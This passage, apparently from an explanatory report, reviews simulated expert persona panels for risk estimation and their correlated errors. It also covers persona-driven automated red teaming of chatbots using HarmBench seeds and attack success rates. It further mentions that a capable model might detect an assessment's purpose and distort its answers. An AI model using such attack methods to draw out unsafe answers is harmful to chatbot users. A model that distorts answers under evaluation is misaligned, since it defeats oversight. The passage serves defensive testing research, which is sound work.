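The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and always within 15%. For open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound because the risk formula multiplies its factors. A panel that underestimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack by half each will estimate one eighth of the total harm. In this study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were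 sometimes more than ten times the personas'.

The personas were also poor at expressing uncertainty. People allowed for more extreme outcomes as the imagined AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems in use. The personas showed no such pattern. Their ranges were often narrow and symmetrical even when the starting figures had a long upper tail. Cutting off that tail lowers the average outcome even if the best guess stays the same. This partly explains why two of the study's nine scenarios implied, oddly, that current AI reduces the risk.

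Murray and colleagues dropped the second round for the personas because early trials showed that it did not significantly change the quality of the estimates. Human panels usually improve with a second round. One likely explanation for the difference is that people learn facts from each other, while personas on the same model already share its knowledge and have all read the same briefing. The personas therefore learn little from the summary except what the majority thinks.

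Only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies had estimates from human experts. The other eight relied on estimates from personas, which one security expert checked for implausible values. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### The ransom question

When Lorenz and Fritz reran this study, their panels' first estimates of the ransom were far too low. For the least capable AI, the median estimate was $180,000 from the GPT-5.1 panel and $175,000 from the Opus 4.1 panel, compared with $550,000 from the human experts.

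The cause was an ambiguous question. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom, and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. It then asked for the average ransom across successful attacks. If that includes victims who pay nothing, the average is 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000. The human experts ignored the non-payers and started from $550,000, while four of the five personas in both simulated panels started from $165,000. The personas' reading was arguably more literal, but the study accounted for the chance of payment in a separate step, so starting from $165,000 would discount for non-payers twice.

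Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the models' reasoning traces, which a model writes before its answer. GPT-5.1's personas also included the multiplication in their stated reasons, but Opus 4.1's mentioned only things like "modest increases", so an analyst who read only those reasons would have missed the problem.

The second round made matters worse. The mediator told the Opus 4.1 panel that the mean was $254,000 and that one expert was notably higher. That expert, the only one to have read the question as intended, cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, commenting, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its figure and correctly suggested that the others were confusing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. Revision is supposed to let good arguments spread through a panel, but the mediator's summary showed Opus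 4.1's lone dissenter that the others disagreed without giving any argument for their lower estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz asked the question again, this time stating that the amount was conditional on payment, and every persona's estimate for the least capable AI came within 6% of $550,000. Repeating a question costs little, since the entire GPT-5.1 version of the ransomware study cost about $11, and it took only 11 minutes. Organisers of a human panel can rarely reconvene it to clarify one question.

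### Attacker counts and distant dates

Some disagreements remained even with better wording. The medians below are for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks. The last row is the product of the two above it.

| Quantity | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
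| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

Both models mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market for ransomware, but put very different figures on them. Estimates of a count can differ more than estimates of a probability, which can't exceed 100%. Sonnet 4.5's personas tended to give lower quantities than the human experts, while Opus 4.1's gave a number of attackers almost six times as high. A hospital that used only one of these base models would not know whether its panel's estimates leaned high or low.

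The written reasons do little to explain such gaps. Lorenz and Fritz had another model sort 1,862 reasons from people and personas by the kinds of argument they contained. These categories explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates than the panel and question alone.

The third human study they reproduced asked 22 scientists how much the melting of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would raise sea levels by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. For 2050 under high warming, the median estimate was about 65 millimetres for both models and 120 for the human panel. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6, about as much as the models differed from people.

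Lorenz and Fritz also added newer observations to the briefing, and GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. The estimate for 2300 with high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. They present this as a demonstration that a finished assessment can be updated with new evidence, and don't claim that the size of the change is right. The new evidence covered only 2018 to 2020 and showed melting very close to the earlier trend, which seems a weak basis for cutting a forecast for 2300 by a fifth.

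### Fifty forecasters on one small model

Barrett and colleagues had earlier tried a much larger panel of 50 simulated experts in 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and technology futurist. All ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model whose training data ended in October 2023. The panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The questions had all appeared after that date, and their outcomes were known by the time of the test. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

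The roles were only one source of variety. Barrett and colleagues also raised the sampling temperature, *T*, which controls how adventurously the software picks each token. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, the chance of picking it is

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)*

Raising *T* brings the tokens' chances closer together. Two tokens with chances of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1 would have about 81% and 19% at 1.5, the setting in this study. Fifty copies of the same persona would also give scattered answers at that setting, so the spread doesn't show that the economist thinks differently from the futurist.

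The final estimate was a weighted average. Each expert's weight was the inverse of the standard deviation of its answers across rounds, so experts whose answers changed less counted for more. Barrett and colleagues regard stable answers as more credible, but an expert can be consistently wrong. An expert that says 90% in every round outweighs one that moves from 60% to 20% after reading a good counterargument, and the formula, taken literally, gives the first expert infinite weight. The weighting therefore penalises the revisions that a Delphi panel is meant to encourage. Weighting experts by their record on questions with known answers, an established practice in human panels, would reward accuracy instead.

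Barrett and colleagues report that their panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events they call 30% likely happen. Calibration is different from accuracy. If 40 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events to expect. A forecaster who says 95% for all the events that happen and 5% for all those that don't is slightly miscalibrated but much more useful.

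The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, captures this. Lower is better, and the score splits into three parts:

*Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty*

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, and uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. The first forecaster scores 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and the second scores 0.0025 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.0025. Barrett and colleagues don't report an accuracy score of this kind. Their panel's probabilities were less extreme than the crowd's, which can improve calibration without adding knowledge. However, the crowd had a large advantage because its forecasts could draw on more than six months of later news.

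Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight possible flaws in an argument that an AI system is safe from misuse by hackers. Seven got estimates between 62% and 73%, although the flaws ranged from companies' reluctance to shut down a product to attacks that stay secret. The results barely changed over ten runs, which the researchers count as a benefit of the method. But the estimates could also be so similar because the small model used a default number for anything "quite likely".

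### Forecasting without personas

Models now forecast far better than GPT-4o-mini did, and job titles seem to explain little of the improvement. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on Metaculus with ten professional forecasters. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a similar tie on its own benchmark in July (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

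*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes such a system as usually an ordinary frontier model inside a program that guides it through a long research process and provides tools and advice on when to hand work to more copies of the model. Some of these bots may well have a persona in their prompts, but the description doesn't depend on one. For the hospital, the obvious alternative to a persona panel is therefore a single strong model with good research tools. Adding more forecasters doesn't make up for weak ones either. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question.

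A good forecasting record is not enough to show that the panel can answer the hospital's question. Lorenz and Fritz point out that a forecast can eventually be checked against an outcome, while a risk model needs a rate that holds under stated assumptions. If one gang tries to break in next year and fails, its chance of success could have been 5% or 40%.

### What other researchers make of simulated experts

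*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists considered human specialists, human forecasters and simulated experts as sources of such estimates. Some participants objected that simulated experts are new and lack empirical support. But there was also strong interest in testing them, because people who understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity are scarce and expensive.

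Jackson and colleagues also object that using a language model to assess how dangerous language models are is circular. A more capable model might even detect the assessment's purpose and distort its answers. They also expect policymakers to distrust simulated estimates even where these are as good as human ones. They recommend combining automated estimates with human oversight, and they consider comparing base models a more urgent research task than comparing prompts. The gap between GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 on the number of attackers is consistent with that priority.

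The research community is small. Malcolm Murray helped to write the workshop report and led both human security studies, and Mario Fritz helped to write both the ransomware study and the paper that reproduces it. Results from other teams are therefore particularly valuable. One of these, *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), is much less favourable. It compares models with six human experts on security surveys. Different models rarely gave similar answers, even with the same persona and prompt, and their similarity to the human answers was low, in most cases zero. The six experts also disagreed widely among themselves, so some of this low similarity would be expected even from another human expert. The paper recommends using simulated experts to explore a subject and generate hypotheses, but not to replace individual experts.

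### Finding the hazards in the first place

A panel can only estimate the risks it is asked about. The chemical industry often lists risks with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team works through the diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments, asks what would happen if, say, the flow stopped or the pressure rose, and records the causes, consequences and safeguards.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% on a measure of similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. A worksheet can therefore closely resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid. The safeguards in the models' worksheets were mainly procedural, such as instructions to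 staff. Lee and colleagues describe one standardised prompt for all the models and mention no assigned roles, so their results are evidence about language models in general more than about personas. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, also found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini carried out two other kinds of safety analysis on their own.

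Lee and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Even so, the hospital's own nurses and technicians should check the list of what could go wrong before any panel, simulated or human, assigns a probability to each item.

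## How many independent opinions a persona panel contains

The hospital's six personas all run on one base model and answer from the same briefing. If all six put the chance of a successful attack near 10%, the head of IT may mistake this for agreement among six experts. If the model is wrong about how gangs attack hospitals, every persona may share the error, and averaging their estimates won't correct it.

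### Why averaging works only when errors differ

Suppose the true chance is 30%, and one persona estimates 20% while another estimates 40%. Each is off by 10 points, but their average is exactly right. If both estimate 40%, the average is also 40%, so the second persona doesn't improve the estimate.

To generalise, write the estimate of panellist *i* as the true value *q*, plus a bias *b* that the whole panel shares, plus an error *eᵢ* that varies from question to question:

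*xᵢ = q + b + eᵢ*

Each *eᵢ* averages zero and has variance *s²*. The average correlation between two panellists' errors is *r*. It is 1 if they always go wrong together and by the same amount, and 0 if one panellist's error gives no clue to the other's. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are *k* variances of *s²* and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *rs²*, and taking the mean divides the total by *k²*:

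*variance of the mean = [ks² + k(k − 1)rs²] ÷ k² = s²(r + (1 − r)/k)*

A larger panel shrinks only the (1 − *r*)/*k* part. The *rs²* part stays however many personas the hospital adds.

With *n* fully independent panellists, the variance would be *s²/n*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of opinions, which is how many independent judgements the panel is worth:

*n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)*

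As *k* grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*.

Take five personas whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The correlations below are only illustrations.

| Error correlation | Standard deviation of the panel's average | Effective number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 points | 5 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 points | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 points | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.8, a panel of a thousand personas would still be worth only 1.25 opinions.

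These formulas leave out the bias *b* because averaging doesn't reduce it. Suppose the five personas' other errors are independent, but all five lean 8 points too low. The typical error of their average is √(8² + 4.5²), or 9.2 points, the same as for five unbiased personas whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. Adding personas could never bring it below 8, so a panel can include every relevant viewpoint and still lack balanced error.

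The same thing happens with other kinds of models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the COVID-19 forecasting models that teams submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It sorted 58 of them into 20 clusters, one of which held 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86. By the formula, those 14 were worth about 1.15 independent models.

### How much personas on one model disagree

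In the first round of Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware rerun, changing the persona made half as much difference as changing the base model (2.4 percentage points against 4.8). After one round of feedback, in which the personas were given the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell by about four fifths, to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4. The models' answers had little chance to converge, since each panel ran on a single model and was given a summary of its own answers.

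Their test with five identical "superforecasters", whose average was close to the specialists', points the same way. These results suggest that the personas' errors are closely linked, but they don't measure the link. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors and distinguishes it from mere spread among the estimates. The two are related. If *D* is the typical difference between two equally accurate panellists (strictly, the root mean square), then

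*D² = 2s²(1 − r)*

A small difference between personas' answers can mean that their errors are highly correlated or just that their errors are small. With the 2.4 points as *D*, if each persona's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation is about 0.28, and the panel is both accurate and fairly diverse. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the correlation is about 0.97, and the five personas provide practically one opinion. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the right answers, which don't exist for the ransomware questions.

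Large differences between the personas' estimates can also mislead. If the head of IT told each persona to add a random number to its estimate, the estimates would differ widely, but their average would be no more accurate.

### Error correlations between personas

Measuring the correlation requires a task with known correct answers. In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) used 570 short medical cases, each with a list of physician-approved diagnoses. For each case, a model generated five relevant specialist personas, which proposed diagnoses, debated them and voted.

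With the open model Qwen-2.5-32B, errors had a correlation of 0.690 between two runs of the same specialist persona and 0.648 between two different specialists. With a Gemma 4 model, the figures were 0.667 and 0.644. The margins of error overlap for both models. Taking the Qwen figures at face value, five runs of one specialist are equivalent to 1.33 independent opinions, and five different specialists are equivalent to 1.39.

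Yet the specialist panel did find more of the correct diagnoses. On Qwen, its recall (the share of correct diagnoses that it listed) was 60.7%, against 53.1% for the plain model and 53.7% for a majority vote over 35 samples from it. This is probably because a simulated cardiologist raises recall by adding one correct diagnosis that the others missed, even if it shares their mistakes on everything else. On several other models, the extra recall came with more wrong diagnoses. Coburn and colleagues also don't report a run with five copies of one specialist going through the same debate, so the debate may account for some of the gain. These results suggest that personas could help the hospital list what might go wrong, even if they add almost nothing when it estimates how likely each item is.

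Personas that work in different ways may give more independent opinions than personas with different specialisms. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave three personas on GPT-5.5 a claim and some evidence, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim. The skeptic looked for contradictions and gaps, the advocate looked for support, and the domain expert checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim. The advocate and the domain expert made much the same mistakes on all six sets of questions, with correlations from 0.67 to 0.93. The skeptic's overlap with the advocate varied more, with a correlation of only 0.29 on single claims from Wikipedia but 0.98 when each item joined four such claims. Applied to all three pairs, the formula gives the panel 1.4 independent opinions on the single claims and 1.1 on the joined ones.

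Even when the skeptic differed, two personas with nearly the same errors could easily outvote it, because the panel decided by majority. Ji also tried seven rewritten sets of persona prompts on 120 test items. The panel got 49 of the items wrong with the original prompts and with every rewrite, which suggests that wording was not the main problem.

The personas that judged story similarity in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) had lower correlations, averaging 0.46 in one set and 0.39 in another with more distinct perspectives. The more distinct personas were also less accurate individually, which offset some of the benefit of their variety.

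At the other extreme, *MARS* (2025) gave some reviewers of a model's answers a conservative persona and others an aggressive one. The personas added no significant variety beyond the randomness of sampling. They also rarely improved the final answers, partly because the aggressive reviewers found fault with correct ones. The correlation between personas evidently depends on the task and the roles, but none of these results justifies counting five personas on one model as five independent opinions.

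### How far mixing base models helps

Running the personas on several base models is the obvious remedy. It helps, though less than the number of competing AI companies might suggest.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would choose them too. But agreement was higher when the models shared a developer and when both were more accurate.

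In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. More capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers discounted the agreement that accuracy alone produces. (Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions.) More capable models also make fewer mistakes, so a panel of them may be very accurate while containing little more than one independent opinion.

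Two studies allow a direct comparison between running one model several times and using different models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used reasoning problems. *SynthAVE* (2026) had 21 combinations of models and prompts check labels for online shopping, and calculated that together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The table lists these results with the medical results from Qwen, and shows how many independent votes a panel of five would be worth. Because the tasks differ, only rows for the same task can be compared fairly.

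| Task | What differs between panellists | Error correlation | Worth of five panellists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Nothing | 0.69 | 1.3 |
| Medical diagnosis | Persona | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning problems | Nothing | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| Reasoning problems | Model, same family | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Reasoning problems | Model, different families | 0.47 | 1.7 |
| Shopping labels | Model or prompt, same family | 0.53 | 1.6 |
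| Shopping labels | Model, different families | 0.34 | 2.1 |

Changing the model lowered the correlation several times as much as changing the persona did. But even five models from five families were equivalent to only about two independent opinions.

Kohli (2026) reached a similar figure with a larger panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not have raised that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual records. On two other sets of questions,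 the best single judge beat the panel, but identifying that judge requires an answer key.

People's errors are also correlated. Kohli estimates that ten human judges are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same material, roughly twice as many as the nine models. Rewording the question did not change the models' correlation, but asking them to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Kohli did not test persona prompts.

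Forecasts of real events, which are closer to what the hospital wants, look worse still. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. The method somewhat overstates the correlation because it counts a 70% forecast as 70 points too high whenever the event doesn't happen, even if 70% was a sensible estimate. Bad luck therefore shows up as a mistake all three models share.

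All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 12, 7 and 14 points. Their average would be 11 points too high, which is the shared bias *b* in the formula. Considering this bias alone, a hospital that averaged all three models' estimates of a possible attack would have had a worse estimate than if it had used only the least biased one. These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may not have the same bias.

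*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) also finds that frontier models' forecasts are highly correlated, and argues for choosing models whose errors complement each other rather than just collecting more forecasts.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent opinions. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family and cross-family pairs after adjusting for the models' capabilities. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. The benefit of combining models seemed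 to depend on how differently they erred. Replacing a single judge with a two-stage system raised accuracy by 10.0 points when the models' errors were least alike and by 3.0 points when they were most alike, although the study had only six such systems.

### Similar arguments

Different models in a panel may also give the same reasons. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, using software that turns text into numbers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. Most answers to "Write a metaphor about time" compared time to a river.

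In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that nobody collected human answers for comparison. They also found that answers to the same request often count as similar even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues used for convergence. But answers in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. In a new collection of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% still mentioned a river.

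Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied, which gives some support to using personas to broaden a discussion. But the similarity of two texts doesn't measure whether their errors are correlated. Two analysts can write nearly identical memos and both be right, or give different reasons for the same wrong number.

### Setting up the hospital's panel

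The hospital has six personas and can choose how many base models to run them on. Suppose the error correlation is 0.65 between personas on the same model and 0.47 between those on different models, roughly the figures for medical diagnosis and reasoning problems. These figures may not hold for ransomware, but they give a sense of scale.

| Arrangement | Average correlation | Effective number of opinions |
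|---|---|---|
| Six personas on one model | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| Two personas on each of three models | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| One persona on each of six models | 0.47 | 1.8 |

Three models capture most of the available gain. They should be of similar strength, because a weak model can reduce accuracy by more than its variety improves it. Kohli's study used nine judges, and removing any one of six of them made the panel more accurate. Running at least one persona on all three models is also worthwhile, because otherwise the head of IT can't tell whether a disagreement between the nurse and the malware analyst comes from the role or the model.

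Giving personas different evidence might also make their opinions more independent. If the briefing wrongly states that the backups work, every persona on every model will probably start from that mistake. Ji suggests giving panellists different sources or tools, but did not test this. The hospital could let one persona search for incident reports while another works only from the network records.

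The hospital should keep every first-round answer, labelled with its persona and base model. Feedback can erase a correct minority view, as it did when Opus 4.1's lone dissenter on the ransom question cut its estimate by more than half. The final round alone would have shown a panel in near agreement. Human experts also move towards each other. Lorenz and Fritz found that one measure of spread within a panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55 for the human experts, from 0.49 to 0.19 for Opus 4.1, and from 0.10 to 0.08 for GPT-5.1, whose personas had differed little to begin with.

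A narrow final spread is therefore poor evidence that the estimate is right. If five final estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an analyst who treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.5 ÷ √5, or about 0.2 points. Yet in Lorenz and Fritz's study, changing the base model moved a persona's final estimate by 4.4 points. Unanimity isn't much better evidence. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The personas' stated confidence is also unreliable, since Ji's personas were right only about 58% of the time when they claimed to be at least 90% sure.

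Lorenz and Fritz recommend the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models as better signs of uncertainty. The hospital could report each model's first-round average next to the final figure. If the models give 6%, 11% and 19%, the head of IT should not present 12% as a firm number. If all three give 11%, they may still share a bias, and only outside evidence, such as records of attacks on similar hospitals, can reveal it.

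## Using personas to design tests that attack an AI system

Before releasing the medical chatbot, its developers want to find messages that make it give dangerous advice, and personas can help write those messages. The main danger is that all the attacks miss a serious flaw, which is more likely if all the personas run on one base model.

### How one model attacks another

Automated red teaming works in a loop. It starts with seed prompts, which are short requests that the model being tested, called the target, should refuse. A model called the mutator rewrites a seed in a way that might get past the refusal. The target responds to the rewritten prompt, and a judge model classifies the response as safe or unsafe. Many programs then build on the more promising rewrites in the next round.

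RainbowPlus, a 2025 program, rewrites prompts to target a given category of risk, such as inciting discrimination, using a given style of attack, such as misspelling words. It looks for prompts that succeed but also differ from one another, because a search that rewards only success can end up repeating one trick. Human testers can do the same work, but they are slow and expensive, and long exposure to harmful content can distress them.

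### What a persona adds

RainbowPlus specifies the topic and technique of an attack but not who is asking. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added a persona, and *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to more models and to human testers. The mutator takes a description of a person and rewrites the seed prompt as that person might phrase it. The target receives only the rewritten message. The mutator can infer a tone, a setting and a pretext from one description, so nobody has to list them in advance.

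Four personas were written by hand. Two are experts in some kind of manipulation, a political strategist and a historian who reinterprets the past. Their descriptions emphasise skills and motives. The other two are ordinary AI users, a stay-at-home mother in Austin and a yoga instructor in Pittsburgh who may distrust mainstream medicine. Their descriptions include age, religion, politics, wealth and daily habits.

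A model can also generate personas to suit each seed:

1. Given the seed and the type of persona wanted (expert or ordinary user), the model writes a new persona.
2. The judge model scores the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the seed. It considers their background, their behaviour, the match between their skills and the topic, and whether they offer an unusual angle.
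3. The program keeps the persona with the higher score. The new one wins ties, which helps to prevent a single high-scoring persona from taking over.

For a seed about mixing medicines, the model might generate a nurse at the end of a double shift. If the nurse scores 0.8 and the yoga instructor 0.5, the program uses the nurse persona to write the next attack. The program assigns these scores before trying the attack, so they are only predictions. They favour people the model expects to ask such a question, so the program may never use an unlikely persona that would have exposed a weakness.

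### Results on six models

The 2026 evaluation used up to 150 seeds from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o was both mutator and judge. The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Qwen2.5 models, all of them old by late 2026. The table shows averages over the six targets, and higher diversity means the prompts shared fewer words.

| Method | Attack success rate | Diversity |
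|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| RainbowPlus + historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| RainbowPlus + political strategist | 0.210 | 0.553 |
| RainbowPlus + stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| RainbowPlus + yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| RainbowPlus + generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| RainbowPlus + generated users | 0.160 | 0.670 |
| Generated experts alone | 0.190 | 0.510 |
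| Generated users alone | 0.142 | 0.535 |

The historical revisionist persona drew 257 unsafe answers per 1,000 attacks, compared with 153 for RainbowPlus alone. Deng and colleagues consider generated experts the best compromise, because these personas raised attack success by 46% and prompt diversity by 7%. Generated users produced the most varied prompts, but they added only seven successes per 1,000 attacks, which could well be chance. The two fixed user personas did worse than using no persona. Personas worked better when combined with RainbowPlus's categories and styles than when used in place of them.

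In the 2025 version, which tested only GPT-4o as a target, the historical revisionist raised success by 144% and both fixed users slightly beat the baseline. Across six targets, the revisionist's gain fell to 68% and the fixed users' advantage disappeared. A persona that works well against one chatbot may therefore not work well against a company's own.

### Motives and circumstances

Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives make attacks succeed, while its everyday circumstances make them varied. A motive gives the mutator a reason for the request, and a plausible reason can make a harmful request look legitimate. Circumstances add vocabulary and a setting, which change the prompt's subject without making a refusal less likely. The words that distinguished successful prompts fit this account, including "narrative" and "spin" for generated experts and "homemade" for the mother.

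The experiment doesn't isolate either cause, and Deng and colleagues call their answer preliminary. The experts had manipulative skills as well as motives. Deng and colleagues also used different instructions to generate the personas, requesting experts who would be "particularly effective" at producing harmful variations but users who would produce "interesting" ones. The historical revisionist, the most successful persona, often set requests in earlier eras. RainbowPlus already included historical settings as an attack style, so the persona may have succeeded because of one known technique. As for circumstances, the mother's prompts were less diverse than the baseline's. A cleaner test would add a motive to the mother's description and change nothing else.

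In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots in mental health conversations with 30 simulated users. They paired each of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with each of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. The researchers instructed the simulator to stay in character while trying to draw out a safety failure.

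The persona, its aim and the combination of the two all affected how the chatbot behaved. Simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally drew little concerning behaviour from the chatbot, except when they sought emotional dependence on it or help with a risky plan. A psychologically healthy persona with the same six aims drew significantly less concerning behaviour than the vulnerable personas. In this setting, a persona's circumstances affected how often the chatbot failed as well as how varied the conversations were. The medical chatbot's developers could also pair each persona with each aim, for example by giving both a new parent and a man with chronic pain the aim of avoiding a hospital visit.

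### What the measures miss

The diversity score comes from comparing prompts word by word:

*diversity = 1 − average word overlap between prompts*

Comparing questions by the words they share can misjudge how similar they are. "Should I see a doctor about this headache?" and "Does my migraine need medical attention?" ask the same thing, but they count as completely different because they have no words in common. "Can my child take this with milk?" and "Can my child take this with codeine?" count as nearly identical because they share six of their seven words, even though only the codeine question describes a serious hazard.

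Deng and colleagues therefore added measures based on meaning. Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers, or embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting the seed's embedding from that of a successful attack shows how the mutator changed it:

*change = embedding of successful attack − embedding of its seed*

The average distance between these changes is larger when successful attacks alter their seeds in different ways. Generated users again scored highest, but they beat the baseline by only 4%, compared with 13% on word overlap. Neither measure counts how many distinct flaws the attacks exposed, which developers need to know because two hundred successful attacks could all exploit one weakness and require only one repair.

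Using GPT-4o as the judge is another weakness, because it also wrote the attacks and was one of the six targets. If it doesn't recognise some kind of harm, it may not attempt that harm when writing attacks or count it when judging answers. The judge's errors could also differ between methods. Suppose that 10% of answers are truly unsafe with or without the historical revisionist persona, and that the judge catches all of these. If it also wrongly flags 6% of the safe answers to ordinary attacks and 17% of the safe answers to the revisionist's attacks, the measured rates will be about 15% and 25%, which would account for almost the whole gap in the table. There is no evidence that this happened, but ruling it out would require human ratings of a sample from each method. In the 2025 version, Deng and colleagues admitted that their judge was imperfect and suggested adding human ratings.

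Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes a safety test for mental health chatbots, reports that an early judge model was more lenient than clinicians, but also that the clinicians' ratings were inconsistent. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Claude models to play the users and score the conversations, and found Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be the safest chatbot. As a check, they retested Sonnet 4.5 alone with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.9 on a ten-point scale. That was still below every other chatbot's original score. Its first place therefore looks fairly secure, but the size of its lead depends on which models play the users and score the conversations.

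Even with a perfect judge, the company can't estimate how much harm to expect from an attack success rate alone. The rate is the share of the testers' attacks that succeed, and real users may rarely send anything like those attacks. Suppose the medical chatbot has a million conversations a month and fails in 25.7% of those that resemble a particular attack. If one conversation in 10,000 resembles it, about 26 users a month get an unsafe answer, compared with about 2,570 if one in 100 does. The rate also ignores severity, since a bigoted essay and a lethal dose each count as one success.

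Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe their work at Microsoft in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. After finding a prompt that draws a harmful response, they may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked or which other prompts would work too. They advise choosing tests by starting with the harm that could follow and working backwards to how someone might cause it. A success rate is more useful for comparing two versions of the same chatbot on the same attacks.

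### Eleven practitioners write their own personas

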